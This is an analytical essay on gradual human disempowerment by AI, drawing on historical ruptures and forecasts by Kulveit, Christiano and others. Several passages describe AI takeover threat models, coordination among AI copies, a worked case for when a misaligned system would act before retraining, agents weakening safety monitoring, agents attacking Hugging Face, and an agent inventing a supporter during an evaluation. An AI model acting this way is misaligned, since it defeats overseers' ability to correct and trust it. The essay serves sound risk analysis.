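In all four cases, the final outcome depended on whether a person or group the main contenders needed would cooperate. Suharto needed officers who would shoot at crowds, and Hitler needed Hindenburg's signature and an army that would stand aside. The Liberals needed the king, and Bolsonaro needed the army commander. This is partly true by definition, since a rupture is a change in who can decide and enforce. The finding is useful only if an observer can tell beforehand which side the enforcers will take. Slater's argument helps because one could have seen by 1995 that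 Indonesia's officers had lost their share of decisions.

The spread of thresholds also fits all four cases. Golkar's leader and most of the economic ministers abandoned Suharto within four days. In Germany, Nazi party membership rose from about 850,000 to about 2.5 million between January and May 1933, as people hurried to join the winners. The Conservative peers of 1911, by contrast, split between fighting to the end, abstaining and voting with the government. In Brazil, the navy commander reportedly offered support for Bolsonaro's plan while the other two commanders refused. But as with Kuran's protesters, people revealed these thresholds only by acting. If the officers in Jakarta had held together in May 1998, historians might now describe their thresholds as high and well spread.

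Other plausible conditions fail in at least one case:

- **An outside shock.** The financial crisis and the Depression came before the two ruptures, but the crisis over the Lords grew out of a domestic budget.
- **Large steps.** The Lords survived a large step in 1911. Suharto took small ones for two decades and still fell suddenly.
- **A strong formal veto.** The Reichstag could cancel any decree, but elections made the veto too costly to use. The Lords lost their veto because they used it.
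- **The ability to retaliate.** Germany's Social Democrats had a police force and the trade unions behind them in July 1932, and did not call on either to fight.
- **A long period of erosion.** It came before the rupture in Indonesia, but the hereditary peers' decline lasted more than a century without one.

The losers' prospects under the existing rules separate the cases better, though not perfectly. British Conservatives could expect to govern again, and Bolsonaro's allies had seats to protect, so both had something to lose from a fight. In Suharto's Indonesia, no opponent could win the presidency by election. Germany fits less well because its parties could still compete in free elections in November 1932, but most voters chose parties that rejected parliamentary democracy.

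Four cases can illustrate these mechanisms but cannot establish how often they operate. Suppose six conditions are unrelated to the outcome, and a coin toss decides whether each is present in each case. Each condition then has a one in eight chance of perfectly separating the two ruptures from the other two cases, and the chance that at least one of the six does so is about 55 per cent. Choosing cases for their different outcomes also makes ruptures look about as common as non-ruptures, whatever their true frequency.

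### Did leaders' choices or luck decide?

The historian Henry Ashby Turner argued instead that the decisive moment in the German case came in January 1933. The Nazis had lost two million votes between July and November 1932, and the economy was beginning to recover. In Turner's view, Hitler became chancellor because Papen wanted revenge on his successor, Kurt von Schleicher, and persuaded the 85-year-old Hindenburg that conservatives in the cabinet could control Hitler. Turner thought a military government was a realistic alternative.

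The argument is a strong explanation of why Hitler took power, but a weaker one of why parliamentary government ended. Schleicher planned to dissolve the Reichstag and postpone the election beyond the constitutional limit, which would also have broken the rules. Hindenburg's choice mattered so much because no chancellor since 1930 had governed with a majority. In 1928, parties could still form a coalition and force the president to accept its leader, so his private opinion of Hitler would have had less effect.

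In Brazil, luck probably mattered most on election day. Bolsonaro would have won a second term if about 1.1 million of Lula's voters, less than 1% of those who cast a valid vote, had switched to him. Two Supreme Court judges reached retirement age in 2023, so he could have gone from two appointees on the eleven-seat court to four. The small steps might then have continued without any need for a coup.

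The failure of the plot also depended on individuals, since another army commander might have agreed to it. Bolsonaro had appointed all three commanders himself, but he had only four years to fill the upper ranks, while Suharto took more than two decades to make the army's leadership dependent on him. A Brazilian coup would also have needed more people to go along with it, because judges, governors and leaders of Congress had independent power and many had already accepted the election result.

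If a break needs one person's agreement, and that person is as likely to agree as to refuse, it has a 50 per cent chance of success. If it needs four such people to agree independently, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. But if one of the four is the army commander and the other three would follow the commander's decision, as in a threshold cascade, the chance returns to 50 per cent because the outcome again depends on one person.

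## Which kinds of institutional change does the handover of decisions to AI resemble?

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their decisions, and those people could refuse, as Brazil's army commander did when Bolsonaro tried to overturn an election. AI systems could gradually remove this check by doing the work themselves. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers of this kind.

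The handover can follow any of the four modes of gradual change. The best evidence comes from software development, where drift, layering and displacement have all begun. Most other workplaces seem to be at an earlier stage.

### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that markets, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems depend on their labour and cooperation. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if its leaders don't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is hard to recognise because no society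 has ever been without it.

The next premise is that AI will weaken both kinds of influence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work, but AI may eventually compete with people at almost any mental task. Firms that kept people in charge would then lose business to firms that put AI in charge.

In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. People might still grow richer through investments or government payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them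 for land and energy.

Customs and beliefs have also needed people to spread them, so those that badly harmed their followers tended to disappear. That limit would weaken if AI systems produced and passed on most writing, images and advice.

Governments depend on people to pay taxes, police, fight and apply the law. If taxes on workers supply 60 per cent of a government's revenue and half the workers refuse to pay, the government loses 30 per cent of its revenue. If taxes on AI profits grow until workers supply only 10 per cent, the government loses 5 per cent from the same refusal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this shift with oil-rich states, whose governments can give less attention to citizens they don't need to tax. The comparison has limits, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

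AI may also be better than people at pursuing goals that already cause harm. For example, a lender that profits when borrowers misunderstand their loans could use AI to find the wording most likely to confuse each customer.

Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can also spread damage between the three areas. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Even a successful correction can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, those people will rely on a government that no longer needs them.

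If losses accumulate in all three areas, people may permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect pressure in this direction but don't measure its strength. Their conclusion also requires that people fail to stop the process while their votes and laws still work, and some critics expect open conflict long before that point.

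### Losing control when nobody gains it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar erosion but emphasizes dependence more. Work managed by AI moves so fast that people need more AI to keep up. Over time they lose the skills to do the work themselves, and essential services can no longer run without AI. Leaders may keep the formal authority to switch the systems off but find it too harmful to use, because a country that removed AI from its army would be weaker than its rivals. Each step seems sensible when people take it because it saves time or money.

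Neither account specifies exactly what people lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. To stay in control, people must be able to change their goals, see what is happening and act on it. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the people and systems that work for them must pursue compatible goals.

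On this definition, people can lose control even if AI doesn't gain any. If the systems that order food for a country's supermarkets all fail in the same week, shoppers can't get what they need, but no AI has gained control over them. In the historical cases, by contrast, Suharto gained the power that the generals lost, and the Commons gained the power that the Lords lost.

Chin and colleagues apply their definition to individuals, organised groups and humanity as a whole, and it may apply at one level but not another. A company that automates its customer service may control its costs better, while its staff lose any say in how to treat customers.

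### The four modes in one office

Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide claims, and its rules require an employee to approve each decision. Ten reviewers each have 400 minutes a day to check decisions. At first there are 200 claims a day, so each gets 20 minutes. AI lets the insurer take on more customers, and the number of claims doubles every six months. After two years the same ten reviewers have 3,200 claims a day, and each claim gets 75 seconds.

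This is drift, because the approval rule has stayed the same while its effect has changed. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewers can properly check only 400 of the 3,200 decisions. They can still veto any decision, but that power doesn't give them more time to check. To make the rule work again, they would have to persuade managers to hire more staff or take on fewer claims.

Layering begins when the insurer adds AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. One agent summarises each claim and another recommends a decision. Staff still make the final decision, but they come to rely on the summary instead of reading the file.

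In conversion, managers keep the approval rule but use it for a different purpose. Approval was supposed to catch mistakes, but managers now want each claim approved within a minute, and they value the signature mainly because it lets the company tell regulators that a person decided.

Displacement happens when the insurer drops the rule, perhaps for small claims first. By then, the reviewers may be catching so few mistakes that they find the rule hard to defend.

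| Mode | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| Drift | Claims per reviewer rise and minutes per claim fall, but the rule stays the same |
| Layering | More decisions start from an AI recommendation, and staff open the original file less often |
| Conversion | Managers reward speed over accuracy, and reviewers miss mistakes that someone has planted as a test |
| Displacement | The written rule or default setting changes, and decisions take effect without review |

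The modes can overlap or come in a different order, and the insurer could stop at any point. For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that approval has become a formality, because the AI may usually be right. If 64 of the 3,200 daily decisions (2 per cent) were wrong, perfect reviewers would approve 98 per cent. Reviewers who caught only nine of the mistakes would approve 99.7 per cent, a similar rate, but let through 55 mistakes a day. Planting known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch is a better test.

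### How carefully do people review AI?

The AI company Anthropic ran a test like this on Claude Code, a programming tool that can run commands on a user's computer. Until recently, users had to approve most commands one at a time. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approved 97 per cent of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

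Users had also been adding exceptions to the approval rule, which is a form of layering. By June 2026 nearly half of the tool's command-line users had set up standing permissions, most of which allowed almost any command. The Decoder reported on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

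In August 2026 Anthropic stopped making manual approval the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. An automated check now decides which commands to block. This is only partial displacement, because users can switch back and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, so users who gave up these decisions may be safer. They may even have gained control as Chin and colleagues define it, since the tool is now more likely to do what they want. But much of the power to define what counts as dangerous has shifted from users to Anthropic.

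Anthropic produced these figures about its own product. The testers weren't risking their own work, so developers may be more careful in practice. Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

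People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work. Some of these rejections were probably matters of taste, but they suggest that people may keep control over goals for some time after they stop checking individual actions.

### How much work have people handed over?

AI companies have probably handed over more work to AI than most organisations have, and they publish unusually detailed figures. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded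 at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Part of the rise may be due to researchers changing which tasks they hand over, rather than to better agents.

Anthropic's AI system Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad request, under human supervision. The figure depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

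Reviewers at both companies face the insurer's problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's programming. Agents at OpenAI worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day supervising them could give each agent workday only about 84 minutes.

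AI agents can complete tasks without deciding which tasks are worth doing. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that people still set research priorities and decided whether to deploy a system. High-level planning was a tiny share of what agents produced. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

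Other professions have been slower to use agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that 81 per cent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 per cent had adopted agents that write and run code.

### AI in public agencies

Some researchers have applied theories of gradual institutional change directly to AI. An early example, *Foundations for the Future* (2021), used Thelen's work to argue that new bodies set up to govern AI would later shape the politics around it. More recent studies look at how agencies use and oversee AI.

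*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) found drift in what American welfare agencies use AI for, how people can appeal and how far written rules cover the systems. It calls this a "ratchet" because the changes are harder to undo than to make. Human oversight was more stable. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a system scores reports of possible child neglect, but the staff who take the calls can override its recommendations, and published figures show how often they do. The study concludes that this kind of oversight blocks drift. The figures make it harder for review to become a formality without anyone noticing, although they can't show whether staff overrode the right recommendations.

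*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that organisations can weaken their control over AI by layering new procedures on top of old ones, because this scatters authority among departments and outside suppliers. For example, if the legal, security and purchasing departments must all agree before anyone can switch off a faulty system, it may run for weeks after staff notice the fault. This is still a hypothesis, and testing it would require comparing how quickly organisations with different amounts of oversight can act.

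Precise rules have a related weakness. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), which draws on Mahoney and Thelen, points out that precise rules leave officials less discretion but also help people who can predict how others will judge compliance. For example, a new government that wanted harsher welfare decisions might learn to get them past every required check.

### Is AI part of the environment or a change agent?

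In Mahoney and Thelen's theory, people change institutions under changing circumstances. AI could be part of those circumstances or one of the actors changing institutions. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes a similar divide in research on AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu mostly treats AI as a factor of production, while others study AI systems as entities whose behaviour needs explaining in its own right.

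Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds even if AI is only part of the environment. People and companies follow their own incentives, and AI changes which choices benefit them. At the insurer, AI has much the same role as the growing city in the example of drifting parliamentary seats. The managers are the change agents, and they resemble opportunists, who have no fixed view of a rule and use it as it suits them.

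The comparison largely holds even if AI systems have no interests, because drift doesn't depend on what AI wants and people can carry out the other three modes for their own reasons. Generals and officials want power, money or safety, but it is unclear whether an AI system wants anything. That is a bigger problem for applying the bargaining models to AI, because nobody can buy off or threaten a side that has no interests.

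An AI system could still be a change agent if its behaviour changed how a rule worked in a way nobody had chosen. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Behaviour like this can change how well a company enforces its rules even if the agents have no lasting aims.

An AI system that hid its aims would be closer to a subversive. Like Brazil's health activists, it would obey the rules while working to replace them, and it might pass every review until it no longer needed approval.

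However, the activists had to find and trust one another, while thousands of copies of one AI model might share an aim from the start. Unlike a health ministry, developers can test a system in thousands of simulated situations and retrain it if it behaves badly, although this helps less if the system can tell a test from real work.

### Can people adapt, or take decisions back?

Institutions have adapted to many new technologies, and people can redesign a review process when they can't keep up with it. If the insurer doubled its reviewers, growth would cancel the benefit within six months. It would do better to keep its original ten and have them check only the 5 per cent of claims that matter most. That is 160 claims a day, so they could spend 25 minutes on each. Control would then depend on who selected the 160. If an AI system did, the reviewers might never see the claims it had misjudged.

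Kulveit and colleagues would reply that earlier adaptations happened while institutions still needed people, who could put pressure on them by striking, resigning or refusing orders. Each handover weakens that pressure. But people keep their votes and legal rights for at least part of the process, so they can still demand better review if they notice the problem early enough.

People can also take back decisions they have delegated. A Claude Code user can restore manual approval by changing a setting. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used to train models and paused part of its training for two weeks.

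Restricting one AI system may just shift work to another. In August OpenAI restricted a model called Astra, and the computing power it assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Increased use of other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline.

Withdrawing the AI system also becomes harder over time. Suppose a person takes an hour to decide a claim without AI. When the insurer had 200 claims a day, it would have needed about 30 people to replace the system. With 3,200 claims a day, it would need about 480, and it employs ten reviewers. The other 470 might be hard to find because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, people have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over.

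OpenAI shows early signs of such dependence. In 2026, one team there stopped holding help sessions for researchers after attendance at such sessions fell as agents took over much of the troubleshooting. The Rundown AI described a survey of 101 people at OpenAI in which the typical respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff for three months' access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that researchers would strongly resist losing the agents.

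Competition makes withdrawal even harder. If one insurer went back to human decisions, it would pay 480 salaries while its rivals paid for ten reviewers and some computing power. A law could impose the same cost on every insurer in a country, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look for ways around such laws. They also expect countries that adopt them to fall behind countries that don't.

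## How should a model of a gradual AI transition represent a sudden break?

If taking decisions back from AI gets harder every year, people may eventually be unable to do it at all. Some forecasters expect no single event to mark the loss, while others expect a breakdown, a seizure of power or a revolt. A useful model would allow all of these endings and show what leads to each.

### Four forecasts

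Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual disempowerment to end in a permanent loss of control with no decisive event.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, forecasts a slow loss of human control followed by a breakdown. AI systems become very good at pursuing what people can measure, which may differ from what people want. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. Some systems also learn to seek influence, and they behave well as long as that serves them. Eventually so much depends on AI that people could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then make a few systems fail, and their failures would push others into situations they had not been trained for.

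Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that readers might not realise AI systems would end up controlling military force. Christiano agreed that some of his wording was understated. He added that a takeover by force would follow even the slower part of his story, perhaps about a year later. Someone looking back might therefore date the break to the takeover, even though people would already have lost control.

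Christiano has since become more pessimistic. In 2019 his median forecast was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that he put the odds at about even if development continued as fast as possible. When Patel (2026) asked him about the next year alone in the interview *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. These figures are one expert's judgement, not the output of a model.

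For modelling, the change in how Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen matters more than the change in how likely he thinks it is. He now argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control. If so, a break could come while most institutions still depend very little on AI.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh forecasts that damage will accumulate until a trigger causes collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her scenario, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly add up. Society could survive each alone, but together they make it less able to absorb a shock, so the final shock need not be larger than earlier ones. Likewise, in the tipping equation used earlier, raising the pressure r from 0 to 0.3 reduces the shock needed to dislodge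 the defenders from 1.0 to about 0.45.

Jedlička himself forecasts that people may cause the break by reacting in advance. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. In the same way, people who expect AI to take over might strike, riot, elect a government that bans it or give that government emergency powers, all before AI can do so. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity", and it could prevent the takeover that people feared.

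Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only positive feedback, in which each loss leads to more losses. They leave out most of the negative feedback that could slow or reverse the process, such as organised resistance. Earlier technologies provoked resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to get rules on the use of AI.

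The objection is a good one, but resistance doesn't always change the outcome. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, and think AI-run security forces might suppress it. Jedlička doesn't specify when resistance would be strong enough to matter. The paper gives good reasons to add negative feedback to a model, but not to assume that this feedback will change the outcome.

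| Forecast | Feedback | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Each handover makes the next one easier | Permanent loss without a decisive event |
| Christiano in 2019 | Influence brings more influence, and failures spread between systems | Many systems fail together |
| Kasirzadeh | Harms add to one another and weaken resilience | A trigger causes collapse |
| Jedlička | Some people come to depend on AI and defend it, while others resist | People cause a break in advance, with an uncertain result |

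### What a model has to contain

Some existing models exclude part of this table by design. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces six risks step by step from hazard to harm. This helps identify safeguards, but the model treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, so it is not designed to show one turning into the other. Chin's distinction between linear and non-linear pathways comes closer to showing this. It draws on Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, in which small failures in a tightly connected system combine into a large one even though each part seems to work as intended.

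A 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama describes AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Jedlička points out that it assumes no outside disruption except limited resources. Nobody in the model can resist, so we can't use it to test whether resistance would work.

To allow all four endings, a model needs at least these quantities:

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Dependence | The share of an institution's work that it currently does with AI |
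| Limit | The level of dependence beyond which the institution cannot withdraw |
| Spread of limits | How much the limits differ between institutions |
| Step size | How much control moves before the losing side can respond |
| Cost of reversal | What people would give up by taking decisions back |
| First mover | Which people or AI systems could seize control, or prevent a seizure, before others respond |

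The limit is probably the hardest to measure. It depends on how many people still know how to do the work, how long customers would wait and whether competitors would withdraw too. An institution could estimate it by switching its AI systems off for a day and recording which work stops. If a hospital can still treat emergencies but can't schedule operations, it has reached its limit in one department before the others.

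The model also needs rules for how these quantities affect one another. For instance, higher dependence usually makes reversal harder, because staff leave or lose their skills. A visible failure might lower dependence by making people more cautious. If a modeller includes only rules of the first kind, every run will end in a loss of control because the modeller's assumptions guarantee it.

### Ten institutions

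Suppose ten institutions start with no dependence on AI, and dependence rises by 5 percentage points a year in each. Each institution loses the ability to withdraw when its dependence reaches a limit, and the limits run from 40 to 85 per cent in steps of 5. The first institution reaches its limit in year 8, and one more does so every year until year 17.

Now suppose that all ten have the average limit, 62.5 per cent. None of them loses the ability to withdraw in the first twelve years, and all of them lose it in year 13. Adoption is no faster than before, and an observer who knew only the average dependence and the average limit could not tell the two cases apart.

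Different limits also give people a warning. If people stop adopting AI after the third loss, they save seven institutions in the first case and none in the second.

The warning may come too late if the institutions affect one another. For example, a court that receives thousands of AI-written claims may need AI to read them. The table shows what happens if each loss makes every remaining institution more dependent. In the last column, adoption stops at the end of the year in which the third loss occurs.

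| Limits | Added dependence after each loss | Years in which losses occur | Most losses in one year | Total losses if adoption stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 85 | None | 8 to 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 40 to 85 | 2 points | 8 to 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 to 85 | 5 points | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| All 62.5 | None | 13 | 10 | 10 |

If each loss adds 5 points to the other institutions, the first loss pushes the second institution to its limit, the second loss pushes the third, and so on, as in a threshold cascade. Varied limits protect the group only if the gaps between them are larger than the effect of each loss on the others.

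Limits can also change. If staff forget how to work without AI, a limit of 62.5 might fall by 2 points a year. All ten institutions would then lose the ability to withdraw in year 9 instead of year 13, even though adoption had not sped up.

None of these losses is a rupture by itself. In year 13 the same ministers, judges and managers might still make the final decisions, and they might not notice that they had passed a limit. A rupture would require someone to use the dependence to change who decides, for example by threatening to cut off a system that the courts cannot do without. The model should therefore record the loss of the ability to withdraw separately from the loss of the power to decide. In Kulveit and colleagues' forecast, the power to decide might be lost so slowly that nobody could date the loss.

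The rule that adoption stops after three losses assumes that people notice the losses and agree about what caused them. Christiano doubts this. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that AI systems could recruit human allies or set groups with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut the systems down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the companies or the government.

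In Jedlička's forecast, people act before the first loss. Suppose a government bans further adoption in year 7, when dependence is 35 per cent. All ten institutions can still withdraw, but many firms and workers already depend on AI for income and have reason to oppose the ban. A ban in year 2 would face less opposition from them, but fewer people would see a need for it.

### Do shared models make institutions fail together?

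Ten institutions that use the same AI model might have serious failures at the same time. Suppose each institution's system has a 5 per cent chance of such a failure in any year. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If they share a model that fails everywhere at once, the chance is 5 per cent.

The average number of failures is the same either way, one every two years. But at least one failure occurs in about four years in ten with independent systems, compared with one year in 20 with a shared model. The shared model will usually look safer until it fails, and people will have had less practice coping without it.

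Dung and Mai (2025) raise the same issue for AI safety techniques. Developers often combine several imperfect safeguards, hoping that one will work when another fails. Three safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail in one case in a thousand if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if the same flaw defeated all three.

Buying AI models from different companies may help less than expected. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random from three wrong answers would have produced a match about 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.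 Another 2025 study, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that AI models used as judges favour models similar to themselves, which would be a problem wherever one AI system checks another.

These studies measured mistakes on set tasks, not attempts to gain control. An incident in July 2026 is closer to the latter. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, examined how AI agents that OpenAI was testing came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

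Most of the activity came from copies of one internal model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes only about 5 per cent to a second model. The agents also had similar tasks and the same reason to cheat, so the incident can't show how much of their shared behaviour came from being copies and how much from being in the same situation. About 500 agents did not join. Those that did mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The incident was not an attempt to take over, but it shows that a modeller can't safely assume that separate agents are independent just because their developers meant to keep them apart.

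Institutions whose AI systems make similar errors may still have different limits. A bank and a hospital might use the same model, but the hospital may have kept enough trained staff to manage without it. Their limits depend mostly on staff, budgets and laws, which vary a lot. A shared model does make the limits more alike in one way, because switching to another AI supplier doesn't help if every supplier's system has the same fault. The evidence so far is stronger for simultaneous failures than for limits at the same level.

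### One chance to seize control, several or none

Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, explains why a slow transition might produce a single decisive opportunity. While AI systems are too weak to take over together, people or other AI systems will stop any system that tries, so every system has reason to behave well, whatever its aims. Once the systems could succeed by acting together, each has reason to join if it expects the others to join, much as in a coup. The same world then has two stable states, one in which people keep control and one in which they have lost it.

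Christiano suggests several ways a gradual transition could lead to a sudden break. A war could make it harder for people to notice and correct problems. A few systems might start to misbehave, which would make a loss of control look more likely and lead others to join. Systems might also signal to one another that it was time to act. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems have to move first.

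Developers' corrections could make the opportunity matter more. If developers punish every small act of misbehaviour, a system may learn to behave well, or it may learn to misbehave only when nobody could correct it afterwards. Christiano thinks it is unclear which it would learn. In the second case, people would see some strange incidents, then a quiet period, then an attempt large enough to succeed. A fall in incidents would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

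Several opportunities are more likely if countries and institutions differ. Shulman imagined a world in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China but Japan's systems remained under human control. Jedlička similarly expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and economies differ. Each local takeover would be a warning to everyone else, as the first losses are in the ten-institution example. Systems with very limited aims would also reveal themselves early. Christiano mentions one that aims only to control a single computer for 30 seconds.

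There might also be no opportunity. AI systems could turn out to be reliable, or people could keep enough control to correct them. Or people could hand over so much control that nobody would need to seize the rest. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, Christiano imagined delegating work to 100 billion AI systems. He argued that people could not reverse this because the AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world and would not want it reversed.

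Shulman doubted that a partial loss of control could last. People with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo earlier damage, while people who could no longer do this would lose nearly everything else. This seems right if people can agree on what to repair. But Kulveit and colleagues mainly argue that competition may stop people from acting even when they have the tools, in which case a partial loss of control could last a long time.

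In the model, the first mover who uses the opportunity can be a person, even if the AI has no aims of its own. If a country's police, tax offices and army all relied on one AI system, a president or company director who controlled it would need far fewer people to cooperate than Bolsonaro did.

### How AI systems differ from human factions

Copies of an AI model may be less likely than human conspirators to betray one another. If ten people plan a coup and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 65 per cent. If ten copies of a model all have the same information and make the same choice, the chance stays at 10 per cent. The researcher Wei Dai similarly argued, in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, that AI systems that could merge or copy themselves would avoid many of the costs that limit the size of human organisations.

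Copying also has disadvantages for the AI systems. If developers discover how one copy misbehaves, they learn something about all the copies and can apply one correction to all of them. A government learns much less about its whole officer corps by questioning one general.

Speed changes the step size, so a process that is gradual on the timescale of the AI systems carrying it out could be a single step for the people meant to supervise it. If AI systems gain control at 0.1 percentage points an hour, people who take a day to respond lose 2.4 points, and people who take a week lose about 17. A committee that meets every 30 days loses 72 points between meetings. Greenblatt reports that in the Hugging Face incident, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages within a few hours of the first one.

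The prospect of retraining could make a system with lasting aims act early, like a declining side in the bargaining models. Suppose its chance of seizing control is 20 per cent now and would be 60 per cent next year. If there is a 50 per cent chance that developers will have retrained it by then, waiting gives it a 30 per cent chance of success, so it should wait. If the chance of retraining is 80 per cent, waiting gives it only a 12 per cent chance, so it should act now. Frequent retraining might therefore lead to early, weak attempts that people could learn from. A system that expects its successor to share its aims has less reason to act early, because it loses little by being replaced.

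Retraining helps less when systems can recognise a test, and Gibbs reports Christiano's view that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. Field describes Christiano's example of a Claude agent that met resistance from a person during a safety evaluation and invented a supporter to argue its case. A human faction can also deceive its opponents, but they usually can't choose its beliefs as developers can choose an AI system's. Developers may still misjudge how well they have done this.

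### Would a speed limit help?

Some people in the AI industry want to slow the process down, which would reduce the step size. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

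The main difficulty is competition. The statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that all slow down but none can risk going first. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate anyway. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

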